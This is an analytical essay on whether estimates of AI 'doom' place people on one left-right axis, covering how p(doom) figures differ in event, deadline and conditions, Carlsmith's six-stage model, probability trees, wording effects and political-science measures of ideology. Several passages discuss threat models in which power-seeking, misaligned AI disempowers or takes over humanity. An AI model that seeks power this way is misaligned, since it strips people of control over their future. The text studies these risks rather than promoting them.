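# Whether views on the probability of AI doom form a single left-right axis

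## P(doom) and the idea of placing people on a line

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who study or build AI disagree about how likely this is, and many of them give their estimate as a single percentage, called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Commentators often also place these people on a line, with "doomers", who think catastrophe is likely, at one end, "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, at the other, and moderates in between. This line is modelled on the left-right axis of politics, and it depends on some fairly strong assumptions about how these people's opinions are related.

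### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Superintelligence means a system that far outperforms people at nearly all of it. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people can give odds on "superintelligence" while picturing different machines. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

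Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish existential risk from catastrophic risk by whether humanity could recover. They define a catastrophe as affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population or more, with the Black Death and the 1918 influenza among their historical examples. Existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover, include extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The possible causes include people using AI as a weapon, misaligned systems doing the damage themselves, and societies coming to depend on AI in ways that nobody chose, so a person can have a high p(doom) without expecting AI systems to turn against people.

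Doom means human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome caused by AI, but people differ on what counts besides extinction. The journalist Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), defines doom as extinction alone, while Grey and Segerie say that it generally also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation.

A p(doom) is one person's subjective probability of an AI catastrophe. As the online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of similar past cases. Despite the fatalistic word "doom", it is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that one is inevitable.

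The term seems to date from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that some of them wanted attention. The term stayed mostly among the site's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn of the danger in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has warned about AI for two decades, would like everyone to drop it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reports that he finds the term unhelpful and would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction.

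In September 2026 the term reached a general audience. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence. Nolan also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Critics called such warnings a marketing stunt. Another Anthropic researcher, quoted by Wright (2026) in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

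### The line as journalists draw it

Shendruk presents p(doom) as a scale from 0 (no risk) to 100 (certain destruction). The news agency AFP put people in order without giving any probabilities, in a guide to the "AI wars" that eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026) a week after Hubinger's post.

The people AFP classes as doomers come mostly from AI companies and universities. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky is further removed from the industry. AFP contrasts the doomers with accelerationists, who believe that technological progress is inevitable and good, and who resist regulation. Its examples include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; the former White House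 AI adviser David Sacks; Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia; and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and considers their warnings overblown. AFP places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the cautious middle.

The middle camp in AFP's guide is made up of companies, unlike the other camps, which are made up of people. The guide describes these companies as talking about safety while they continue to build AI and try to stay on good terms with Washington, but it doesn't report how likely any of them considers doom. A company could behave this way whether its managers put the probability at 1% or 30%, so the guide gives no reason to think that the middle camp holds a moderate view of the risk.

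AFP's guide defines the two outer camps by different criteria. Doomers hold a belief about danger, while accelerationists want a particular policy, usually to build quickly under few rules, and often have money at stake. The guide includes LeCun among the accelerationists because he rejects the doomers' belief, but this makes him a sceptic, someone who thinks doom very unlikely, and a sceptic need not want speed. Everyday use of "doomer" also blurs the distinction between belief and policy, since people apply the word, often as an insult, both to those who think doom likely and to those who want AI development stopped.

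Other writers sort the same people differently. The historian Nils Gilman, in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy* (2026), puts Anthropic in a "reasonable middle", although AFP lists its chief among the doomers. His range runs from the annihilation of humanity to an enormous economic boom, and he places Anthropic in the middle because of its forecast that AI could bring growth of 15% a year and push unemployment among knowledge workers to 18%. Gilman puts Elon Musk, who predicts growth of 100% a year or more, at the boom end, but Musk also signed Tegmark's pause letter. Anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may consistently expect great wealth from it and fear extinction too, and so belong at both ends of Gilman's range.

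AFP's line also leaves some people out. In the blog post *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Alex Wennerberg describes the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx, who has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that inflates the companies' products and hides more ordinary harms. Marx's dismissal of doom would put him next to Andreessen, but he criticizes the industry that Andreessen finances.

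### Three claims in one

Anyone who says the debate forms a left-right axis is making at least three claims. Some can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Estimates of p(doom) may not belong in a single order, because they may answer different questions. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several questions that the term may stand for. Two are the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Two more are conditional, asking how likely we are to die shortly after AGI arrives, if it does, and how likely we are to die if superintelligence arrives. One person's answers to these questions can be far apart. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it arrives. Their estimate of the conditional risk is 90%, but their estimate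 of the risk from superintelligence this century is 9%, the product of the two figures, so the same beliefs could place them near either end of a scale from 0 to 100.

Writers also sometimes change the deadline when they repeat an estimate. In September 2026, Hubinger spoke of "the next decade", which ends in 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the date as 2030. Wright puts Hubinger's new figure next to an older one of around 80%, but the older figure was for existential risk, which covers more than extinction, and Wright gives no deadline for it. The two figures therefore don't show that Hubinger changed his mind.

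The second claim is that a person's place in the order predicts their other beliefs, as a position on a political axis does. A voter's opinion on taxes is often a fair guide to their opinion on welfare, which is why "left" and "right" are useful summaries of many opinions. If the AI debate works the same way, someone's p(doom) should roughly predict when they expect AGI, how hard they think alignment is, how much they worry about lost jobs or misinformation, and whether they want a pause. The claim could be false even if everyone had answered the same question, just as people's heights are comparable but predict almost nothing about their politics.

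*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found that people dismiss doom on different grounds, which is a reason to doubt that sceptics all belong at one end of a line. Five speakers thought other threats, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, were more credible. Four objected to the effects of the fear itself, but that category covers both the complaint that it obstructs progress and the complaint that it draws attention away from more concrete harms, and these point towards opposite policies. Two argued that nobody can validly assign a probability to an event with no precedent and no known mechanism. People who hold this last view reject the p(doom) scale rather than placing themselves low on it.

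Worried people do not all draw the same conclusion either. After the September quarrel, Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. In *P(doom)* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher wrote that he shared the essay's observations and most of its concerns but felt "in strong opposition to it". Musk endorsed a slower pace, and so did Sam Altman, even though AFP places the company he heads, OpenAI, in its middle camp.

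Part of the reason is that a probability does not settle what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Two people who both put doom at 10% can weigh those dangers differently, so one may be a moderate, who seeks small changes in how companies develop AI, and the other a radical, who seeks large ones. Still, a few exceptions cannot refute the second claim, because it is about tendencies. Testing it takes answers from many people to many questions.

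The third claim is that the centre of the order is more likely to be right than the ends. In politics the centre is appealing because a compromise can be a fair way to settle a conflict of interests, which has little to do with truth. This reason does not apply to probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 90%, the midpoint is not more accurate just because it is halfway between them. A better argument for the centre is the statistical one that errors may partly cancel out when many people estimate the same quantity. This argument depends on the first claim, because averaging answers to different questions makes no sense, but not on the second, because one can average the estimates of people who agree about nothing else.

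The second claim could be true even if the first is false. The economist Tim Harford observes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people make predictions for many purposes besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. If people quote a p(doom) partly to show which side they are on, their numbers might predict their other opinions fairly well even if they are of little use for predicting the future.

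### Left and right as an analogy

Calling the divide "left-right" compares it to political ideology. It means that opinions about AI line up on a single axis, as political opinions supposedly do, not that doomers vote for the left or accelerationists for the right. Whether the divide follows party lines is a separate question, because beliefs about AI could form an axis unrelated to party, or form no axis even if one party's supporters worried more than the other's.

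AFP's guide gives no clear evidence either way. The leading accelerationists it describes have considerable influence in the White House, but the political action committees they fund give to both Republicans and Democrats who promote AI growth. Anthropic is leading an effort to match that spending.

Opponents of the AI companies are no more united. The audience at a talk by Marx laughed when Wennerberg asked why the activists who fear extinction have so little to do with the protesters who fight data centres, given that both criticise AI.

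## What a single estimate of doom measures

Ranking people by their estimates of doom shows who is more worried only if they all answered the same question. Questions about doom differ in the event, the deadline, the assumed conditions and the causes included, and most estimates in circulation leave at least one of these unspecified.

### Event and deadline

Many people who give a p(doom) have an AI takeover in mind, in which AI systems gain lasting control and humans can no longer decide their own future. A takeover need not kill everyone. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, most people would have little reason to act differently if they thought a takeover had a 10% chance of causing literal extinction rather than a 90% chance, because humans would lose control of the future either way. But the difference matters when comparing estimates. Someone who puts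 the chance of a takeover at 20% would put the chance of extinction by this route at 2% if they held the first view and 18% if they held the second.

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published several estimates of the risk from AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, but attributed only about half of that to a takeover. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same ten years at 46%. Any of these could be reported as his p(doom), though the largest is more than twice the smallest.

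The blog post *The spectrum of views on AI safety* points out that a longer deadline can only raise the probability of doom. The estimate also depends on which moment counts as doom. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions make no practical difference, from a visible takeover and from the death of every person. Someone who expects AI systems to gain irreversible control in 2035 and kill everyone in 2045 would give a high probability of doom by 2040 if doom means losing control, but a low one if it means everyone dying.

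A reader can't reliably convert an estimate of doom by one date into an estimate for another. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is the same every year. But people who worry about superintelligence usually expect most of the danger around the time it arrives, so their estimate for next year could be far below 1% or far above it.

### Recent estimates compared

Six statements by people who work on AI show how much the event and the deadline vary.

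| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Deadline in the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | none |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none |
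| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | maybe 20% | misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | within a year |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | about 10% | AI takeover | next year |

Hubinger's estimate is the most precise about the event. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, and Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) reproduces it with its date, 9 September. His ">10%" is a lower limit, so it fits someone at 11% as well as someone at 60%. He was replying to Coxon, who had spoken of "the end of the decade", which may be why the date 2030 later became attached to Hubinger's number. Samuel Marks, a colleague who joined the exchange, widened the event to "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no figure.

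In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die". This is almost the same event that Hubinger named, but Irving sets no deadline. The two might agree completely, because a person can think extinction is 15% likely by 2036 and 50% likely eventually.

Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, chose a much wider event. In the post that Wennerberg quotes, he gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally". His reasons include death and enslavement, but also collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars. A war that AI systems provoked could count even if nearly everyone survived. His 20% is therefore not a probability of extinction, which he may consider much less likely.

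Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, attributes the same words to Christiano, probably wrongly. Wennerberg had quoted the passage at greater length five days earlier, and he also describes a *New York Times* reporter's reply to Shlegeris about it. Christiano's own figure, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is half as large and concerns a different event.

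Amodei gave his range of 10 to 25% in an October 2023 interview on Logan Bartlett's podcast. It covered failures of the AI itself, misuse by people and states, conflicts that AI might provoke between them, and society's inability to cope. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported his 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no room for outcomes in between, which suggests a rough division of the future rather than a measurement. Amodei also said that he hated the term p(doom).

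Other writers have since given Amodei's figure both milder and more severe meanings. Ronacher, who found the range on Wikipedia, describes it as the chance of "something bad happening". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Amodei's 25% as evidence that influential people had long shared Hubinger's position. It places the figure next to Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% for extinction, although Amodei had not given a probability of extinction.

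Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% don't show that Amodei is more worried, because Hubinger's number covers only extinction in the next decade, which is just one of the ways things could go very badly. Hubinger must therefore put the probability of Amodei's outcome at 10% or higher, possibly well above 25%. Shlegeris and Hubinger are even harder to compare. Shlegeris's short deadline lowers his number, while the wider range of outcomes he counts raises it, and we can't tell from the two statements which effect is larger.

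### Conditions and causes

Some probabilities assume that something else happens first. Christiano gave several of these within about a week in November 2026, in a series of talks and interviews. Wilkins quotes him as saying that there would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows down. Both figures are compatible with his 10% estimate for a takeover next year, because developers may slow down and a system that could overthrow a government might not do so.

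Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that Christiano also told the audience at one of the talks that an AI accident was the most likely reason for most of them to die. That ranks AI above heart disease and every other single cause of death. It doesn't necessarily mean that AI will kill most of the audience, because the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

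An estimate that assumes nobody intervenes doesn't include a forecast of how people will react. In 2023 Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50% if nobody made any effort. He doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent, because a company that only wants a good product has reasons to fix some of the problem. Someone could share his 50% estimate and have a much lower or higher p(doom) than he does, depending on how much they trust companies and governments to act.

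The causes vary too. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and a few people using AI to concentrate power in their own hands, and notes that these can happen together, so their probabilities do not simply add up. If someone gives 10% to a catastrophe from misalignment and 5% to each of the others, the chance of at least one lies between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the causes overlap. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 19%.

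Reducing one cause of doom may make another more likely. AI systems that reliably obey their owners would remove much of the danger from misalignment, but they would also be useful to a small group trying to seize power. Good news about alignment could therefore lower one person's p(doom) but leave another's unchanged or even raise it.

### How one number hides different beliefs

Even two people who agree on the event, the deadline and the cause can reach the same number for different reasons. The probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a product of three others:

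P(doom) = P(built) × P(misaligned, given built) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned)

"Built" means that, before the deadline, someone builds AI powerful enough to be a threat. Each later factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose Ana doubts anyone will build such a system soon but thinks it would probably be misaligned, while Ben is almost sure someone will but expects alignment to work.

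| | Built | Misaligned, given built | Catastrophe, given misaligned | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.098 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.100 |

Ana and Ben would both say "about 10%", so they would be at the same point on the line. If rapid progress convinces them both that someone is certain to build the system, Ana's estimate jumps to 49%, while Ben's rises only to 10.5%. If they learn instead that alignment is as hard as Ana thought, Ben's estimate rises to about 47% and Ana's doesn't change.

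If Ben persuades Ana about what will be built, or Ana persuades Ben about alignment, they will agree about more than they did before, but their estimates will be almost 40 percentage points apart. Two people with the same p(doom) may also respond differently to the same news, which matters in a year like 2026. Mowshowitz describes many people bringing their forecasts forward in November after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of progress. Such a report gives Ana a strong reason to raise her p(doom) but gives Ben almost no reason to change his.

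### Carlsmith's six stages

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. The AI systems he considered have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and can predict how power over people and the world would help them.

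| Stage | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
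| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the stages multiply to about 5%. Grouped in pairs, the stages correspond roughly to the three factors above, at 52%, 26% and 38%. His estimate covers disempowerment, with or without extinction, and excludes misuse. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky had already named a general objection to such calculations, the "multiple stage fallacy". He argued that a writer can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Six stages at 90% multiply to 53%, and six at 70% to only 12%, so a little too much caution at every stage greatly lowers the result. People hesitate to write 98% even where they should. They also tend to forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages have happened, which may mean their general view of AI was wrong. And they overlook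 routes that skip a stage. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination, though multiplying Silver's estimates gave him only about a 2% chance.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection to Carlsmith's report. His own probabilities for the stages were so high that their product exceeded 75%.

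The reply is that multiplying the figures is valid if each one really does take the earlier stages as given, because the product is then exactly the probability that all the stages happen. Anyone who thinks the figures are too low can raise them, as Soares did, and readers can then see where the disagreement lies. The same method can also bias estimates in the opposite direction. A pessimist could make survival look improbable by listing the stages it requires (companies notice the problem, governments act on it, the remedy works). One useful check is to estimate both doom and survival in stages and see whether the totals add up to 100%.

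This reply answers the complaint about multiplication but not the one about missing routes. If a catastrophe can happen without passing through one of the stages, the product doesn't include it, however carefully each stage is estimated, so Carlsmith's total is best read as the probability of one path to doom.

### A tree of threats

A tree of alternatives can include several paths. At the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, a team led by Sean Herrington built a website on which users estimate their p(doom) branch by branch. As Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate*, the team wanted a structure that people with very different opinions could accept, so it relied on rules of probability. If E is the dreaded event and A is the set of possible worlds in which AI makes it more likely, then

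P(E) = P(A) × P(E, given A) + P(not A) × P(E, given not A)

The tree repeats this step, dividing the worlds that AI makes more dangerous into those where a single AI causes most of the danger and those where several do. The single-AI branch then separates systems that have some internal model of the danger from those that don't, such as a simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation. The last split distinguishes AIs that expect the harm they cause from those that cause it by mistake. The team had given little thought to mistakes by powerful and otherwise well-aligned AIs before building the tree, and considered them significantly more likely afterward.

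The tree's labels specify several things that a bare p(doom) leaves open. Users choose the event, which may be anything from the release of a bioweapon to everyone's death, and a time limit such as 30 years. They also state whether the numbers express their "inside view", based on their own understanding of how things work, or an "outside view" that takes other considerations into account. Hinton, for example, has said that his own view of the risk is above 50%, but that he quotes 10 to 20% to allow for the opinions of others. The tree's total includes catastrophes without AI, so only the AI branches count towards a user's p(doom).

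The site also calculates which disagreements matter. In Herrington's example, user A gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if the danger comes from several AIs, and user B gives 15%. If B persuades A on this point alone, A's total rises by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that A gives this branch a 44% probability, since 44% of five points is 2.2. Agreeing on a single branch can also move the totals further apart, as it did for Ana and Ben.

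Commenters objected to the choice of branches. One thought it irrelevant whether an AI has an internal model of catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. A team member replied that any shared structure will contain parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. This is a limitation, because someone whose estimate depends mainly on the chance of an international treaty has to work that chance into several branches, where other users cannot see it. The site's ready-made "worldviews" of prominent people deserve less weight than users' own trees, because an AI generated them from public statements and the people themselves have not endorsed them.

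### How the question changes the answer

The form of a question also affects the number people give, even if its meaning stays the same. After a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was several per cent. When the institute asked for odds of "one in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was below one in a million.

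This test changed two things at once, so the difference may come from the odds format, the examples or both. In a percentage format, 1% can feel like the smallest sensible answer, whereas "one in X" makes it easy to write a very large X. The examples may also have helped people grasp how unlikely rare events are, or only suggested that small answers were appropriate. The respondents were not AI specialists, and experts who have thought about the question for years might be less affected by these changes. Still, a gap this wide is a reason not to compare one group's percentages with another group's odds.

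Wording also affects specialists' estimates. In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate was higher for a question that named loss of human control as the cause than for a more general one, even though a general event cannot be less likely than one of its special cases. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar pattern in 1994. Their subjects put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when other subjects estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. Naming the parts of an event makes them easier to imagine, so listing threats in detail may raise a person's total estimate, while dividing the path to doom into many necessary stages may lower it.

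One person's estimate can also vary. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% on a third without having learned anything new, and he advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Axios observes that people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. We may therefore learn little about two people's beliefs from a difference between 10% and 15%, even if they answered the same question.

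### Estimates that can share a scale

*The spectrum of views on AI safety* gives an example of a question without most of these faults: how likely is power-seeking AI to gradually disempower humanity within the next decade if there are no regulations? The question still needs a criterion for disempowerment, and everyone should answer in the same format. With those additions, a person who says 30% is more worried about that outcome than a person who says 3%.

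Two people's estimates can sometimes be ranked even when they answer different questions. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 30%, and another puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 20%, the first is more pessimistic about both events, because the wider event includes the narrower one. This works only when the higher number belongs to the narrower event, which is rarely true of the estimates that journalists compare.

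People still disagree widely when the question is precise. When Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assign their own probabilities to Carlsmith's stages, their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75% (Soares). They all considered the same stages and the same deadline, so most of that spread must come from their beliefs about AI.

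## What it takes for beliefs to lie on one axis

P(doom) works like a left-right axis only if it helps predict people's other opinions about AI. Political scientists measure how well one opinion predicts another among voters and legislators, and researchers can apply the same methods to beliefs about AI.

### Constraint among voters

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) called how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others "constraint". In the United States of the 1950s, for example, someone who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, was probably a conservative who also opposed nationalising industries. Researchers can measure the degree of constraint with correlations. A correlation is 0 for unrelated answers, 1 for answers that match perfectly, and negative for answers that run in opposite directions.

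Converse thought that little of the constraint between beliefs comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on tax cuts. He thought broad principles tie some opinions together, but that the main source of constraint is other people. A few thinkers combine ideas into a package, and their audience learns "what goes with what", often without learning why. Some of these packages look arbitrary to outsiders. The Shakers, a celibate sect, wore plain dress and kept apart from the world like the Amish, but they did not share the Amish distrust of machines. They prized labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine.

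In 1956 Converse's team asked a national sample to assess the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9% mentioned one but didn't rely on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged parties by which social groups they helped or hurt. One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for workers, but he wanted private business to run housing and electricity.

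People may hold well-organised opinions without being able to describe the principle behind them, so Converse also looked at correlations between answers to specific questions. He compared candidates for Congress with the general public in 1958.

| Average correlation, ignoring direction | Candidates | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
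| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic issues predicted their opinions on foreign issues slightly better than voters' opinions on one domestic issue predicted their opinions on another. There may be a similar gap over AI, which some researchers and commentators have thought about for years and most people have not. So evidence of an axis among specialists would not show that the public has one.

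Scholars still disagree about Converse's conclusion. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) cites a 2017 update by Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe that supports it. The paper also cites others who think left and right describe most people's preferences "whether they realize it or not".

The American pattern is also unusual. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines surveys from 96 countries to measure the correlation between people's social and economic views in each. The correlation was highest in the United States, at 0.54, while the median was 0.01. In ten countries where the two sets of views went together, the correlation rose from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the most interested third. Elsewhere, interest made no difference. Following politics closely may teach people which views go together in their country,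 but it doesn't seem to create a link where none exists. People who study AI closely may likewise end up with opinions that don't lie on a single axis.

### One dimension in Congress

Legislators are much more predictable than voters. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed nearly all the recorded votes in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985, which contain about 10 million choices by individual legislators. In the simplest version of their model, each legislator has a position on a line, and so do the two possible outcomes of each vote. Legislators usually vote for the nearer outcome, so the midpoint between the outcomes separates likely supporters from likely opponents. Poole and Rosenthal computed the positions that made the actual votes most probable, without using information about party.

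One dimension classified about 80% of the choices correctly, and a second added only three percentage points. Guessing that everyone votes with the majority would already be right about 67% of the time, so the single dimension removes about two fifths of the errors from that guess. The fit has since improved. *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) described the latest Congresses as nearly one-dimensional, with its model classifying at least 90% of choices correctly.

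Poole and Rosenthal also ran a test that would suit the AI debate. They sorted the votes of the 1977–78 House by subject and used each group of votes to place members on a separate line. The distance between two members on the social welfare line correlated at about 0.9 with their distance on government management, and at 0.7 to 0.8 with their distance on foreign policy and defence. If beliefs about AI form an axis, ranking people only by their answers about AI's capabilities should give a similar order to ranking them only by their answers about controlling it.

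Legislators line up so well partly because Congress has two parties. The model fitted badly only in 1815–25 and the early 1850s, both times when a major party was collapsing. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated legislatures with between one and fifteen true dimensions. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few of them, the standard method found only one or two dimensions, regardless of the true number. Even votes with no ideological content, such as those on how to distribute funds, fit the line if the parties take opposite sides.

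Congressional procedure may also help make voting one-dimensional. Leaders choose which proposals reach a vote, and members all answer the same yes-or-no question. A narrow agenda could make politics look simpler than it is, but Poole and Rosenthal found no sign that voting was less one-dimensional in Congresses with more varied business. This was a weak test, however, because their measure of variety changed little from one Congress to the next.

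The AI debate has few of these features. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026). Voters did answer yes-or-no questions about data centres in 41 local ballots that autumn, and the industry lost 40 of them, but someone can vote against a data centre over their electricity bill without having any opinion about doom.

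AI politics has no parties of its own. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six factions in American AI politics, including one for AI safety, one for AI ethics and two for different kinds of populist. She objects to a campaign spending tracker that sorts political groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", because these labels hide the factions. If elections keep pushing the factions into two camps, AI politics could come to look as one-dimensional as Congress without anyone changing their mind about the risk.

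If views lie on a single axis and each question divides it at one point, the two ends can never be on the same side against the middle. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes such alliances in Congress, where legislators from both extremes supported the same bills. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) finds the left-wing senator and Donald Trump's former strategist on the same side of the public backlash over AI. Opinions about AI could still have an axis of their own, with Sanders and Bannon at the same end.

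### Factor analysis with four questions

Most systematic evidence about beliefs on AI comes from questionnaires rather than votes. Researchers often use factor analysis to infer a few unobserved quantities, called factors, from the correlations among many answers.

Suppose a survey asks four questions. Two are about capability: how soon AGI will arrive, and how fast AI will improve after that (the speed of "takeoff"). Two are about control: how hard alignment is, and how hard it will be for governments to manage AI. Higher scores mean more worrying answers, such as earlier AGI or harder alignment. Let the two answers in each pair have a correlation of 0.6, and let *c* be the correlation between any capability answer and any control answer.

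| | Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | 1 | 0.6 | *c* | *c* |
| Takeoff | 0.6 | 1 | *c* | *c* |
| Alignment | *c* | *c* | 1 | 0.6 |
| Governance | *c* | *c* | 0.6 | 1 |

If we rescale each of the four answers to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 4. The first factor is the weighted sum of the answers, with squared weights adding up to 1, that varies most from person to person. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

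The variances of these sums are the eigenvalues of the table. A number is an eigenvalue if multiplying the table by some list of weights gives the same list back, multiplied by that number. Three kinds of list work here:

- With equal weights on all four answers, every row gives 1 + 0.6 + *c* + *c*, so the eigenvalue is 1.6 + 2*c*.
- With positive weights on capability and negative weights of the same size on control, it is 1 + 0.6 − *c* − *c*, or 1.6 − 2*c*.
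- With opposite weights on the two answers in one pair and none on the other pair, it is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. There are two pairs, so this eigenvalue occurs twice.

The four eigenvalues always add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 gives the share of the variance that its factor explains.

| *c* | Eigenvalues | First factor | Second factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 70% | 10% |
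| 0.2 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 50% | 30% |
| 0 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

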